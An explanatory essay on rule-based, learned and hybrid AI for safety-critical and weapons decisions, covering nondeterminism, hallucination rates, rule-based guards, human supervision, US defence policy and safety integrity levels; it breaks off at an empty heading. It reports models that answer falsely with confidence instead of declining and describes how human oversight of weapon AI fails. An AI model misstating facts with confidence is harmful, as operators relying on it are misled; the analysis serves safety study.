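# Statistical, rule-based and hybrid AI for safety-critical decisions: required reliability and the evidence on rule-constrained systems

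## Rule-based, statistical and hybrid systems

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people or damage property or the environment. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists flight controls, anti-lock brakes, ventilators, train protection, reactor shutdown and missile guidance as examples. Military writers use "kinetic" for settings in which a decision leads to physical force, such as firing a weapon. No safety-critical system is free of risk. Engineers call one safe when its risk falls below a level that society tolerates, and that level differs between commercial and military use of the same aircraft.

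For decades, people wrote down what the software in weapons, cars and aircraft should do, and engineers checked the software against that description. Since about 2012, much of the progress in artificial intelligence has come from another method, in which a computer adjusts millions or billions of numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. Software built this way makes mistakes that chatbot users tolerate. Engineers and policy analysts disagree about whether it belongs in weapons, cars or aircraft, and about how far written rules, used alone or to constrain a learned component, can make these machines safe enough.

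### One drone, two ways to keep it out

Suppose a drone must stay out of a rectangular zone that runs from 3 to 5 kilometres east of its base and from 1 to 2 kilometres north. The drone flies in straight lines between points on the map called waypoints.

A rule-based (or symbolic) system follows rules, logic or equations that people wrote down. For example, a programmer can write a condition that refuses any waypoint (x, y) in the rectangular zone where 3 ≤ x ≤ 5 and 1 ≤ y ≤ 2. Anyone can read the condition and test it at the corners of the rectangle, and if the zone moves, the programmer can update the four numbers.

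A statistical, or learned, system starts from records of past flights in which pilots kept clear of the zone. A neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights, takes in position, heading, speed and wind and produces a steering command. Training adjusts the weights until the commands resemble the pilots'. The network may well handle gusts better than any program written by hand, because the records contain skill that nobody put into words. But no single weight specifies the boundary of the zone. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) notes that certifiers of conventional aviation software link each requirement to specific lines of code, and a neural network has no such lines. If the zone moves, someone has to collect records of new flights and train the network again.

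Stadelmann (2025), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, illustrates the same contrast with the parabola y = x². A symbolic program that contains the formula returns the correct y for every x. A curve fitted to eleven slightly noisy measurements of the parabola stays close to it where the measurements are dense, but drifts away where two neighbouring measurements are far apart. The fitted curve still returns a value in that gap. Similarly, if no recorded flight approached the zone from the north with a strong tailwind, the drone's network will still produce a command in those conditions, and nothing in the command will indicate that it is a guess.

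### Determinism, correctness and predictable errors

A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output, and correct if that output is right. Its errors are predictable if someone can say beforehand where it will go wrong. Writers on this subject often treat these three properties as one, but Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, splits guaranteed performance into accuracy and consistency and asks for both.

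The waypoint rule shows how a program can execute its rule perfectly and still be unsafe. The points (2, 1.5) and (6, 1.5) both lie outside the rectangle, so the program accepts them, and the drone flies straight through two kilometres of forbidden zone every time. The fault is in the specification, the precise statement of what a system must and must not do. It covers only waypoints, although its author meant it to cover flight paths. But a careful reader can find this error by sketching the route, and checking the whole line instead of only its two ends removes it permanently.

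In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) defines symbolic AI as deterministic and "connectionist" AI, meaning neural networks, as non-deterministic, so that a network's output will differ when it is run again on the same input. That is a fair description of a chatbot as users experience it. It also holds, in a sense, for a system that keeps learning in service, because the network itself changes. The US Federal Aviation Administration calls such systems "learning AI" and distinguishes them from "learned AI", which stays static in operation, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

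The definition is wrong as a general statement about neural networks. Once training ends and its weights are fixed, a network performs a fixed calculation, and it is deterministic if the code that runs it is. Engineers can even determine how long it will take to run. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) describes networks compiled into predictable C code, one of them guaranteed to finish within 82.83 milliseconds, under its 100-millisecond deadline.

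A chatbot can give different answers to the same question because its language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and chooses each at random. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities and draws one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. Setting a parameter called temperature to zero removes this randomness, so the model always picks the token with the highest score. The answers still vary because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A busy server processes many users' requests together, and the size of that batch changes the order of additions inside the network. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one scores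 higher, and that changes the rest of the answer.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab reports sending one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". Both are true, so this variation did not involve an error. When the company rewrote the computation so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten computation was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate timing test.

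Other measurements point to the same cause. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each input twice on its own, and the model's choice of token never changed. When they put the same inputs into a batch of 32, 62 of 32,640 choices changed. Even a few changes can matter, because one early change in a long chain of reasoning can redirect everything after it. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models without sampling on twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. The accuracy of one small reasoning model on competition mathematics varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The variation disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic in place of 16-bit. An engineer who controls the hardware can therefore make a language model deterministic, if the delay and extra computation are acceptable.

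Determinism makes a system's behavior repeatable, so a test result stays valid and an investigator can replay the moments before a crash. It does not make the system's output correct. Cummings gives the example of a hypothetical drone whose vision software labels a truck as a tank with high confidence. If that software were deterministic, it would label the same image "tank" every time. Her chart of risks has an axis for determinism, but she adds that estimates of uncertainty could serve as the measure instead, which suggests that unreliability worries her more than variation does. Her argument about unreliability holds despite the faulty definition.

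In the field, a system rarely receives exactly the same input twice. Two camera frames of one truck, taken a thirtieth of a second apart, differ in thousands of pixels, and even a deterministic network may classify the first as a truck and the second as a tank. The National Academies reproduce a well-known case in which an image classifier labeled a school bus an ostrich after a change to the image too small for the eye to notice.

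Experiments with agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software, also show that determinism neither guarantees reliability nor is required for it. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) gave three agents the same desktop tasks three times and measured the share of tasks that each agent completed on all three attempts. Deterministic decoding raised that share from 12.5% to 18.0% for one agent and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. An agent can also succeed without repeating the same steps. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) had a model classify the clauses of a contract 100 times. It succeeded in at least 97% of runs, but only 56% of runs exactly matched the most common sequence of steps, mostly because the model worded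 its plan differently each time. For a safety engineer, such variation makes auditing harder but is otherwise a minor concern.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take from aviation and nuclear engineering the view that foreseeable failures are preferable to rarer ones that arrive without warning. They tested 15 language models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and asked each model after every task how confident it was. In the newer models, average confidence was closer to the average success rate. But on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, the newer models' confidence was no better at distinguishing successes from failures. An operator would need that distinction to know when to step in.

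Stadelmann gives an example of how odd the errors can look. A model read a riddle in which a surgeon, "who is the boy's father", declines to operate, and answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. An older riddle, to which "the mother" is the right answer, appears widely on the web. An operator in a control room would not have predicted this error, though someone who knew the training data might have.

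### Where rules run out

Rules cover the cases their writers foresaw. Outside those cases, they may give no response or a harmful one, a weakness engineers call brittleness. In 2023, a Russian jet flew close to a US Air Force MQ-9 drone, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller, and the Air Force lost the drone. Cummings, who classes drones as symbolic AI, points out that the drone had no rules for protecting itself in such a case, and that time delays prevented its remote operators from intervening.

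Rule-based systems have a deeper limit in perception. If the drone's order changes from "stay out of this rectangle" to "do not fly over crowds", someone has to write a condition on pixel values that picks out crowds and nothing else, in rain, at dusk and from any height. Nobody knows how to write it. Stadelmann describes a gap between error-prone measurements and clean logical statements, one that even CYC, a project that spent about a person-century encoding facts and rules by hand, did not close. Machine learning took over wherever people could not put the desired behaviour into rules.

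The National Academies frame the choice around closed worlds, which engineers have fully mapped and modelled, and open worlds, which contain unmapped obstacles, road conditions and vehicles. One way to keep a rule-based system safe is to restrict its operating domain, the conditions it was designed and approved for, until that domain is nearly a closed world. This is possible on a fenced test range but not on a city street, where a self-driving car needs learned perception.

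Training a statistical model seldom removes every error, even on the training examples, and success on those examples does not guarantee any level of accuracy on new images. A learned model should not be trusted on inputs that its training data does not cover, but coverage is hard to define for camera images because any two pictures differ greatly when compared pixel by pixel. Existing methods also have trouble detecting that an input is new, and inspecting the model's weights does not reveal where the gaps in coverage are.

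### Five hybrid designs

A hybrid system combines a learned component with rules, a solver or a checker. The designs below differ mainly in what must be correct for the system to be safe.

| Design | How it works | Where the trust sits |
|---|---|---|
| Guard over a learned controller | A network proposes each action; a rule-based guard blocks, changes or replaces any that break a rule | The rules, the sensor readings they use and the fallback action |
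| Learned perception with rule-based decisions | A network turns sensor data into labels such as "crowd"; rules choose the action | The labels |
| Language model with a solver | The model translates a request into formal constraints; a solver, a program that searches for answers satisfying them, does the rest | The translation |
| Checked decision table | A computer works out the best action for each listed situation from a probabilistic model; engineers check the table | The probabilistic model and the list of situations |
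| Rules built into training | Training penalises outputs that break a rule | The training, since nothing checks the output in operation |

A guard keeps the drone out of the rectangle however bad its network is, provided that the position reading is right and the guard checks paths as well as waypoints. But when a rule depends on learned perception, the network's errors can defeat it. A rule against firing on trucks doesn't protect anyone in a truck that the network has labelled a tank. Carchidi nevertheless wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years on neuro-symbolic AI (close combinations of learning and logic) for safety-critical uses. The National Academies, whose report Carchidi cites in support, are less enthusiastic about existing systems, which they describe as improvised stacks of perception and reasoning parts that do best in simulated environments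 and generalise poorly to new tasks.

A solver can also correctly solve the wrong problem, which is harder to notice. If an operator tells a drone to keep east of the river until dark, and the language model drops "until dark" when translating the instruction, the solver will plan a route that stays east of the river even after dark.

The checked decision table fits the definition of a hybrid only loosely, because its entries can come from optimisation without any learning. Engineers add learning when they compress the table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) does this for HCAS, a system that advises aircraft on horizontal turns to avoid a collision. Small neural networks reproduce an average of 99.65% of the table across 40 subsystems, and lookup tables supply the entries that the networks miss. The combined answers match the original table in every situation it lists, but the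 design does not define answers for situations between the listed points.

Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets its specification, is another way to check such networks. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that researchers proved exact safety properties of a network for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It puts the practical limit of that method at a few thousand neurons, far fewer than modern vision and language models have.

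Rules built into training give the weakest assurance. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's work on batching shows why, although their rule concerned decisiveness rather than safety. They added a penalty to the training objective, max(0, m − g), where g is the gap between the model's two highest token scores and m is the gap they wanted. The penalty was zero when the gap was at least m and grew with any shortfall. Flips fell by 35%, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The remaining flips happened at the same typical gap as before, and the largest disturbance from the hardware had not shrunk. Similarly, a drone trained with a penalty for entering a forbidden zone would probably enter it less often, but the penalty would not limit how far it might stray inside in wind conditions that its training never covered.

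## The argument that chatbot error rates are unacceptable in weapons

Proposals to put rules around a learned component usually start from a claim about the component on its own: it makes too many mistakes, and they are too hard to foresee, for decisions that can kill. For weapons, the fullest version of this claim is the position paper by Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University. She wants governments and other organisations to prohibit generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or sound, from controlling or guiding any weapon. Her argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

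1. Generative models produce false outputs at substantial rates.
2. Nobody can predict when they will do so.
3. In a weapon, a false output can kill people.
4. Human supervisors cannot catch the false outputs in time.
5. Generative models should therefore not control weapons.

She would lift the ban once developers can reliably predict hallucinations (false outputs that a model presents as fact) and have physical test ranges. A model that fails often might eventually be allowed if engineers could list beforehand all the conditions in which it fails.

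Chatbot users have been far more forgiving of errors. Carchidi recalls that Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft AI, predicted in 2023 that hallucinations would largely disappear by 2025. In November 2025 Google's chief executive was still warning against "blind trust" in AI output. ChatGPT had some 700 million weekly users by then. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does little harm, because the reader can check it or ignore it.

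Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, partly agrees with Cummings. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive (Amodei, 2026) called frontier AI, the most capable systems available, "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. His objection is narrower than that of Cummings, who rejects generative AI in weapons even as an assistive tool. He considers partially autonomous weapons vital, and he lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the jobs that Claude already does for the US military. An admission that one's own product falls short deserves some weight, but Amodei published it during a contract dispute and gave no failure rates.

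In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute base their argument on engineering practice rather than on any particular hallucination rate. They say that defence systems already have to meet established risk thresholds, and that AI developers are replacing those thresholds with weaker and vaguer ones.

### How often current models are wrong

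Most of the evidence Cummings cites concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It hallucinated at a rate of 28.6% in scientific writing and 58% in legal analysis. She gives rates of 33% to 79% for later OpenAI models. She also cites a test in which a model hallucinated at a rate of 27.6% when summarising news, even though it used retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a model documents to draw on.

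Some of this evidence is out of date. For example, she uses GPT-4's failures at route planning to argue that generative AI cannot reason about space. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could do most of the basic tasks in its robotics test, which measures how well language models understand, plan and act in the physical world.

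Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, also publishes current hallucination rates from its AA-Omniscience test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. In autumn 2026, the reported rates for leading models ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

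Those percentages are easy to misread because they leave out correct answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 11%. Out of 100 questions, the model therefore answers about five wrongly, which is 11% of the 42 it does not get right, and declines or partly answers the other 37 or so.

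The company also publishes an overall score, which equals the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The figures marked "about" below are calculated using this score.

| Model | Correct answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
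| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

The two Claude models answer more questions correctly than the two Gemini models but also give more wrong answers, because they guess more often instead of declining to answer. A model with little knowledge can still have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest on the test, at 8%. Reasoning effort also affects the rate, which for Carbon is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high.

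Models have improved quickly on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported at the test's launch that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, and all four models in the table now give far more right answers than wrong ones on the revised test.

Several of the best generative models therefore still err at substantial rates, as the argument assumes, though a developer can lower the rate considerably by having the model decline to answer more often. But none of these figures measures the error rate per decision in a weapon. The questions test recall of facts, and none of the six fields is military. A model's score on tax law can't be used to estimate how often it would mistake a truck for a tank, and neither can the older figures for legal analysis and scientific writing.

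### Must language models hallucinate?

Cummings thinks nobody can eliminate hallucinations, and a theorem gives this view some support. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala considered facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help you work out a stranger's.

Suppose that 20% of the birthdays stated in a model's training text appear there exactly once. A statistical method due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing uses the share of items seen once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. Here it implies that about 20% of the birthdays people state next will be missing from the training text. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match real frequencies, must therefore put about 20% of its probability on birthdays it has never seen. It has no way to tell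 the true ones from the false ones, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to false statements. In outline:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − calibration error − small terms

The result covers models that answer freely and facts that have to be memorised. It sets no minimum error rate for arithmetic, where a rule determines the answer, or for telling trucks from tanks, where examples share a pattern.

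A model can also decline to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and three colleagues illustrate this with a simple machine that never hallucinates because it answers only what it can from a stored list and a calculator, and otherwise responds "I don't know". They argue that real models guess partly because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, so a model that is 10% sure scores higher on average by guessing.

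Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the tester wants. A model with probability p of being right can then expect a score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

from answering. This is positive only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a model should stay silent unless it is more than 90% sure.

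AA-Omniscience deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of t = 0.5, so a model that is 51% sure still gains on average by answering. That threshold would be too low for a weapon. If a wrongful strike counted as 999 times as bad as a correct one is good, and holding fire counted as zero, the threshold would be 99.9%.

Abstaining at such a threshold works only if the model's estimate of p is accurate at that level, which is much harder than being roughly right about trivia. Holding fire must also be safe. A drone that does not attack a doubtful truck misses an opportunity, but a ship may be lost if its defences do not fire at an incoming missile.

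### Predicting the errors

Gemini 4 Argon's results are evidence against the claim that nobody can predict when a model will be wrong. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 48 right and two wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest. A model that declines mostly when it would have been wrong is in effect predicting its own errors. Claude Opus 5.5 was much worse at this, with about 65 right answers to 17 wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues' results for general assistants suggest that the skill may not carry over to longer tasks.

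Researchers have also tried to detect hallucinations from outside the model. In one method that Cummings cites, semantic entropy, they ask the model the same question several times and group the answers by meaning. If a fraction pᵢ of the answers falls into group i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 1. A high value suggests that the model is hallucinating. But the method misses errors that the model repeats consistently, since their entropy is also 0.

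Stadelmann, Philipp Merkt and Kasey Barr review several such techniques and conclude that none fully prevents confident errors on unfamiliar inputs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus similarly wrote in 2018, in a passage that Carchidi quotes, that it is fairly easy to build a system that works in a limited set of circumstances but hard to guarantee that it will work in new ones. That guarantee is even harder to give in war, because the enemy has a strong incentive to create circumstances that the designers never saw.

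Some errors are very regular once someone has found them. In one example from Carchidi's report, three language models of the 2024 generation wrongly answered more than 85% of questions of the form "What happened second, this or that?", mostly because they chose the first event. In another, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a standard test varied by 45.6% depending on which punctuation mark separated the examples in the prompt. An engineer could guard against either problem but probably wouldn't have thought to look for it. Cummings hopes researchers will find such patterns. If they found that a car's vision system hallucinates in tunnels because of shadows, she suggests, the car could brighten its headlights there.

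Even rare errors add up when a system makes many decisions. Stadelmann describes a visual inspection system that is right about 95% of individual images. Some items need 30 images, and the chance of at least one mistake on such an item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. This assumes the errors are independent. If they tend to occur together, for example because glare spoils every image of an item, the chance is lower, possibly not far above 5%. But a drone that examines 30 unrelated vehicles on a patrol with the same accuracy would have close to a 78.5% chance of making at least one mistake.

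### What a supervisor can catch

A false output in a weapon can kill, but the risk depends on the task. Cummings notes that mislabelling a truck as a tank may not matter on a reconnaissance flight but matters enormously in an attack. In principle, having a person check each target the machine proposes could bring the risk of many attack decisions closer to that of reconnaissance. Her argument therefore depends on the premise that human supervisors will fail to catch the machine's errors.

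Her two reasons are that operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure become overloaded, and that overloaded operators are prone to automation bias, which means following a machine's recommendation without questioning it. Her evidence is thin, since she cites only a 2004 paper of her own for automation bias. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr draw on a wider psychological literature and add boredom as a cause, arguing that people with no real influence over a decision slip into approving whatever the machine proposes.

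Supervision can fail even without bias. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, a number of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street because the traffic lights were out. Carchidi writes that the sudden, widespread failures appear to have overwhelmed the company's remote operators. A remote team sized for occasional requests can't cope when one cause confuses many vehicles at once, and a jammed signal or a new type of decoy could confuse a fleet of drones in the same way.

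Time pressure varies a great deal between weapons. An operator defending a base against incoming drones may have only seconds, while officers planning a strike on a building may have hours or days, enough to compare a model's output with other intelligence. The premise that humans cannot catch errors in time is convincing for drone defence but much weaker for planned strikes, unless commanders use the machine's speed as a reason to shorten the review.

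Stadelmann and two co-authors accept much of Cummings's diagnosis but propose training rather than a ban. In one hypothetical case, a system ranks a site as a likely target because it resembles hostile sites from earlier conflicts, but an operator who knows the area recognises that civilians now use it for logistics. They want soldiers to learn where their system goes wrong by practising with it in "co-learning labs", while engineers use recordings of the sessions to adjust the system to the team. They call parts of this scheme speculative and report no trial in which it reduced errors.

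### Development time as evidence

Cummings supports her case by comparing how long different technologies took to develop. Armed forces grade new technology on a readiness scale from 1 (basic research) to 9 (ready for use), and engineers test a design and find its weaknesses in the middle grades, 4 to 6. By her count, military drones spent 30 years in development, from 1965 until the Predator entered service in 1995, and US regulators did not allow commercial drones to fly until 41 years after development began. Self-driving cars had four years of military work, in a series of contests run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and six more at Google before a first limited service in 2015. Generative AI had no military development and reached the market in six years, from a 2014 paper on image generation to the language model GPT-3 in 2020. She concludes that its developers skipped most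 of the middle stage, so nobody understands how these systems fail.

Carchidi finds this comparison especially useful, but the numbers depend heavily on the start and end dates chosen. US forces flew Pioneer reconnaissance drones in the 1991 Gulf War, four years before the Predator. The 2014 paper introduced a technique for generating images, while GPT-3 descends from separate work on predicting and translating text. GPT-3's development took nearly 20 years if counted from the neural language models of the early 2000s. Years of development are also only a rough measure of how much testing engineers did in realistic conditions and what they learned from it, which is what matters. Her point that generative AI has had little such testing for weapons still holds without the table of dates.

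### The case for using AI in weapons

Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter, who advocate military AI, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that human control is already "often more nominal than real" and that militaries should let AI work without excessive human intervention once fighting starts. Cummings quotes them as an example of unfounded optimism. They describe the human supervisor's position much as she does, but disagree with her about whether the machine is good enough to work unsupervised.

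Speed is the most practical argument on their side. When the defence company Anduril and OpenAI announced a partnership in December 2024, they said its purpose was to detect, assess and respond to aerial threats in real time. People can also die because a human decides too slowly during a fast-moving attack, so a ban would lead to deaths if the machine would have reacted correctly. It is doubtful that a language model would, but less doubtful for a conventional tracking system with no generative component.

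A related argument concerns how machines compare with people. Soldiers under fire are tired, frightened and short of information, and Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr list overconfidence, stress and fixation on a first impression among the known weaknesses of human judgment. They allow that a model may do better on average than people at a given task. Cummings gives no human error rate for targeting to compare with her hallucination figures. This leaves a gap in her argument, because a 5% error rate would be terrible if people erred 1% of the time but good if they erred 15% of the time.

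Cummings uses the 1991 US bombing of an Iraqi plant to show how much knowledge and intuition a difficult targeting decision needs. A sign in English identified the plant as a baby milk factory, but the United States bombed it on the grounds that the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons. People made that decision with the expertise they had, and whether the factory was a legitimate target is still disputed.

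A fair comparison of people and machines would need to measure how errors cluster as well as their average rate. The two make different mistakes, and copies of one model share the same ones. If a soldier misidentifies a certain kind of vehicle, the error usually stays with that soldier, whereas a fault in a model could appear on the same day in every drone that carries it.

Cummings herself raises another objection, that learned systems mature through use. Self-driving cars sometimes brake hard for objects that aren't there, and developers did not know how common this "phantom braking" was until they had data from real roads. She concedes that a generative model probably could not mature in simulation alone. She proposes building physical test ranges with public and private money, and funding a national research programme on hallucinations. Ranges would expose many faults without endangering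 civilians, though an enemy's improvisations are hard to stage in advance.

The word "AI" creates confusion on both sides of this debate. Cummings complains that people use it for very different systems, but she uses "hallucination" both for a chatbot's invented facts and for phantom braking, which comes from a car's perception network. Evidence about perception networks is relevant to weapons that recognise targets from images, even if they contain no generative AI. If that evidence justifies a ban, the ban should cover those weapons too.

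In a later paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, Cummings (2026) calls for rigorous governance and testing of AI-enabled weapons rather than outright bans, because AI has so many civilian uses. She still describes generative AI as highly unsuitable for weapons. The two papers are compatible if the strict prohibition applies only to generative models, but that distinction then needs evidence specific to generative models, and much of that evidence comes from GPT-4.

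### US policy and the Anthropic dispute

The 2025 paper states that the US Defense Department insists on a human in the loop for any weapon that uses AI, but the written policy is looser. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, subject to realistic testing and, for many types, approval by senior officials. It calls on designers to minimise the probability of failures that lead to unintended attacks but sets no maximum failure rate.

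In 2026, a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the question of who judges whether a model is reliable enough. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes the dispute, drawing on the court's opinion. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare". In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth (the administration has renamed the Defense Department the Department of War) directed officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Under such a clause, a supplier cannot refuse a lawful use because it considers its model too unreliable, so the military and its testers decide. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the clause on 26 February. He wrote that he had offered to work with the department on research to improve reliability, but it had not accepted.

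The department then declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal from military systems. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) also reports that a judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation unlawful in August, and that Anthropic was considering a further appeal. The Washington ruling depended on whether the department had enough support for finding a national-security risk under procurement law, and did not establish that Claude or any other model is reliable enough to control a weapon.

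### The proposal to fund neuro-symbolic research

A ban on unreliable models leaves open how to build reliable ones. In a report for the New Lines Institute, a US think tank, Carchidi argues that machine learning alone may never be reliable enough for safety-critical work. Carchidi proposes that the US government coordinate the $1.5 billion programme of neuro-symbolic research through its National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office. The National Science Foundation would separately spend $80 million to $100 million over five years on an institute devoted to one application. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would convene experts to develop new performance measures for neuro-symbolic systems and decide whether civilian autonomous systems need their own readiness scale.

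One of several objections Carchidi answers is that learned components will always make errors, so engineers should isolate them from the rest of the system instead of pursuing near-perfect accuracy. Carchidi replies that if the system depends on the learned component, its errors threaten the whole system, and if it doesn't, most of the benefit disappears. This reply overlooks components that matter for performance but not for safety, like the network that flies the guarded drone. How much the guard reduces performance is a practical question, and the answer differs between machines.

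Another objection is that neuro-symbolic AI is unproven. Carchidi agrees that it is a long shot, but compares it with neural networks in the 1980s, when the National Science Foundation funded John Hopfield, who later won a Nobel Prize for that work. The programme would also cost little compared with private investment in machine learning, so it would be a hedge that required few cuts elsewhere. This is a reasonable case for research, but it doesn't show that the hybrids will work, and the comparison with neural networks leaves out the many long shots of the 1980s that failed.

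One of those was DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993 and aimed to produce autonomous weapons and battlefield advisers, partly with rule-based symbolic AI. In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that such systems would "act inappropriately in unanticipated situations", because designers cannot foresee every circumstance a machine will meet. Carchidi quotes them to show that the reliability problem is old. They were criticising hand-written software, but their objection is almost the same as the one Cummings now makes against neural networks.

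## Required failure rates and what testing can demonstrate

To derive the established risk thresholds that Khlaaf and West defend, engineers first estimate how often a machine would hurt people without safeguards. They then decide, usually with a regulator, how much risk society will accept, called the tolerable risk. Safeguards must reduce the estimated risk to that level or below.

Tolerable risk also changes over time. The National Academies point out that the Wright brothers accepted far more danger than anyone accepts when flying today. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, or one fatal accident in about 25,000 years for someone who flies every day.

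### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC)'s general standard for electronic safety systems. In an overview of it, IEC (2022) gives the example of a hazard that would kill one person about every 10 years without protection. An automatic shutdown that fails one time in 80 when needed would reduce this to about one death every 800 years. The standard sorts such risk reductions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and a factor of 80 falls in the lowest.

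| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* tabulates two failure scales, one for safeguards that wait for an emergency and one for those that work all the time. A sprinkler system may face one fire in 20 years, so engineers use the probability that it will fail when a fire occurs. A brake controller works continuously, so they count its dangerous failures per hour. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, sets the boundary between the two types at one demand a year, where the scales roughly agree. A system that faces one demand a year and fails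 on one demand in 10,000 fails about once in 88 million hours, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a safety function, such as "open the valve within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar". It covers the whole chain from the pressure sensor to the valve, so a neural network in that chain is only one possible source of failure. Many functions don't need the strictest level. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights could need SIL 1 and that the flight controls of a fly-by-wire aircraft could need SIL 4.

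HSE's guidance also assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant will fail to take the right action on about one demand in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the figure might be one in a hundred. On these figures, a person who checks a machine reduces the risk by a factor of about 10, or 100 at best. Cummings's doubts about supervisors of weapons are therefore close to what process engineers already assume about operators with clear alarms and written procedures.

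### Aircraft and cars

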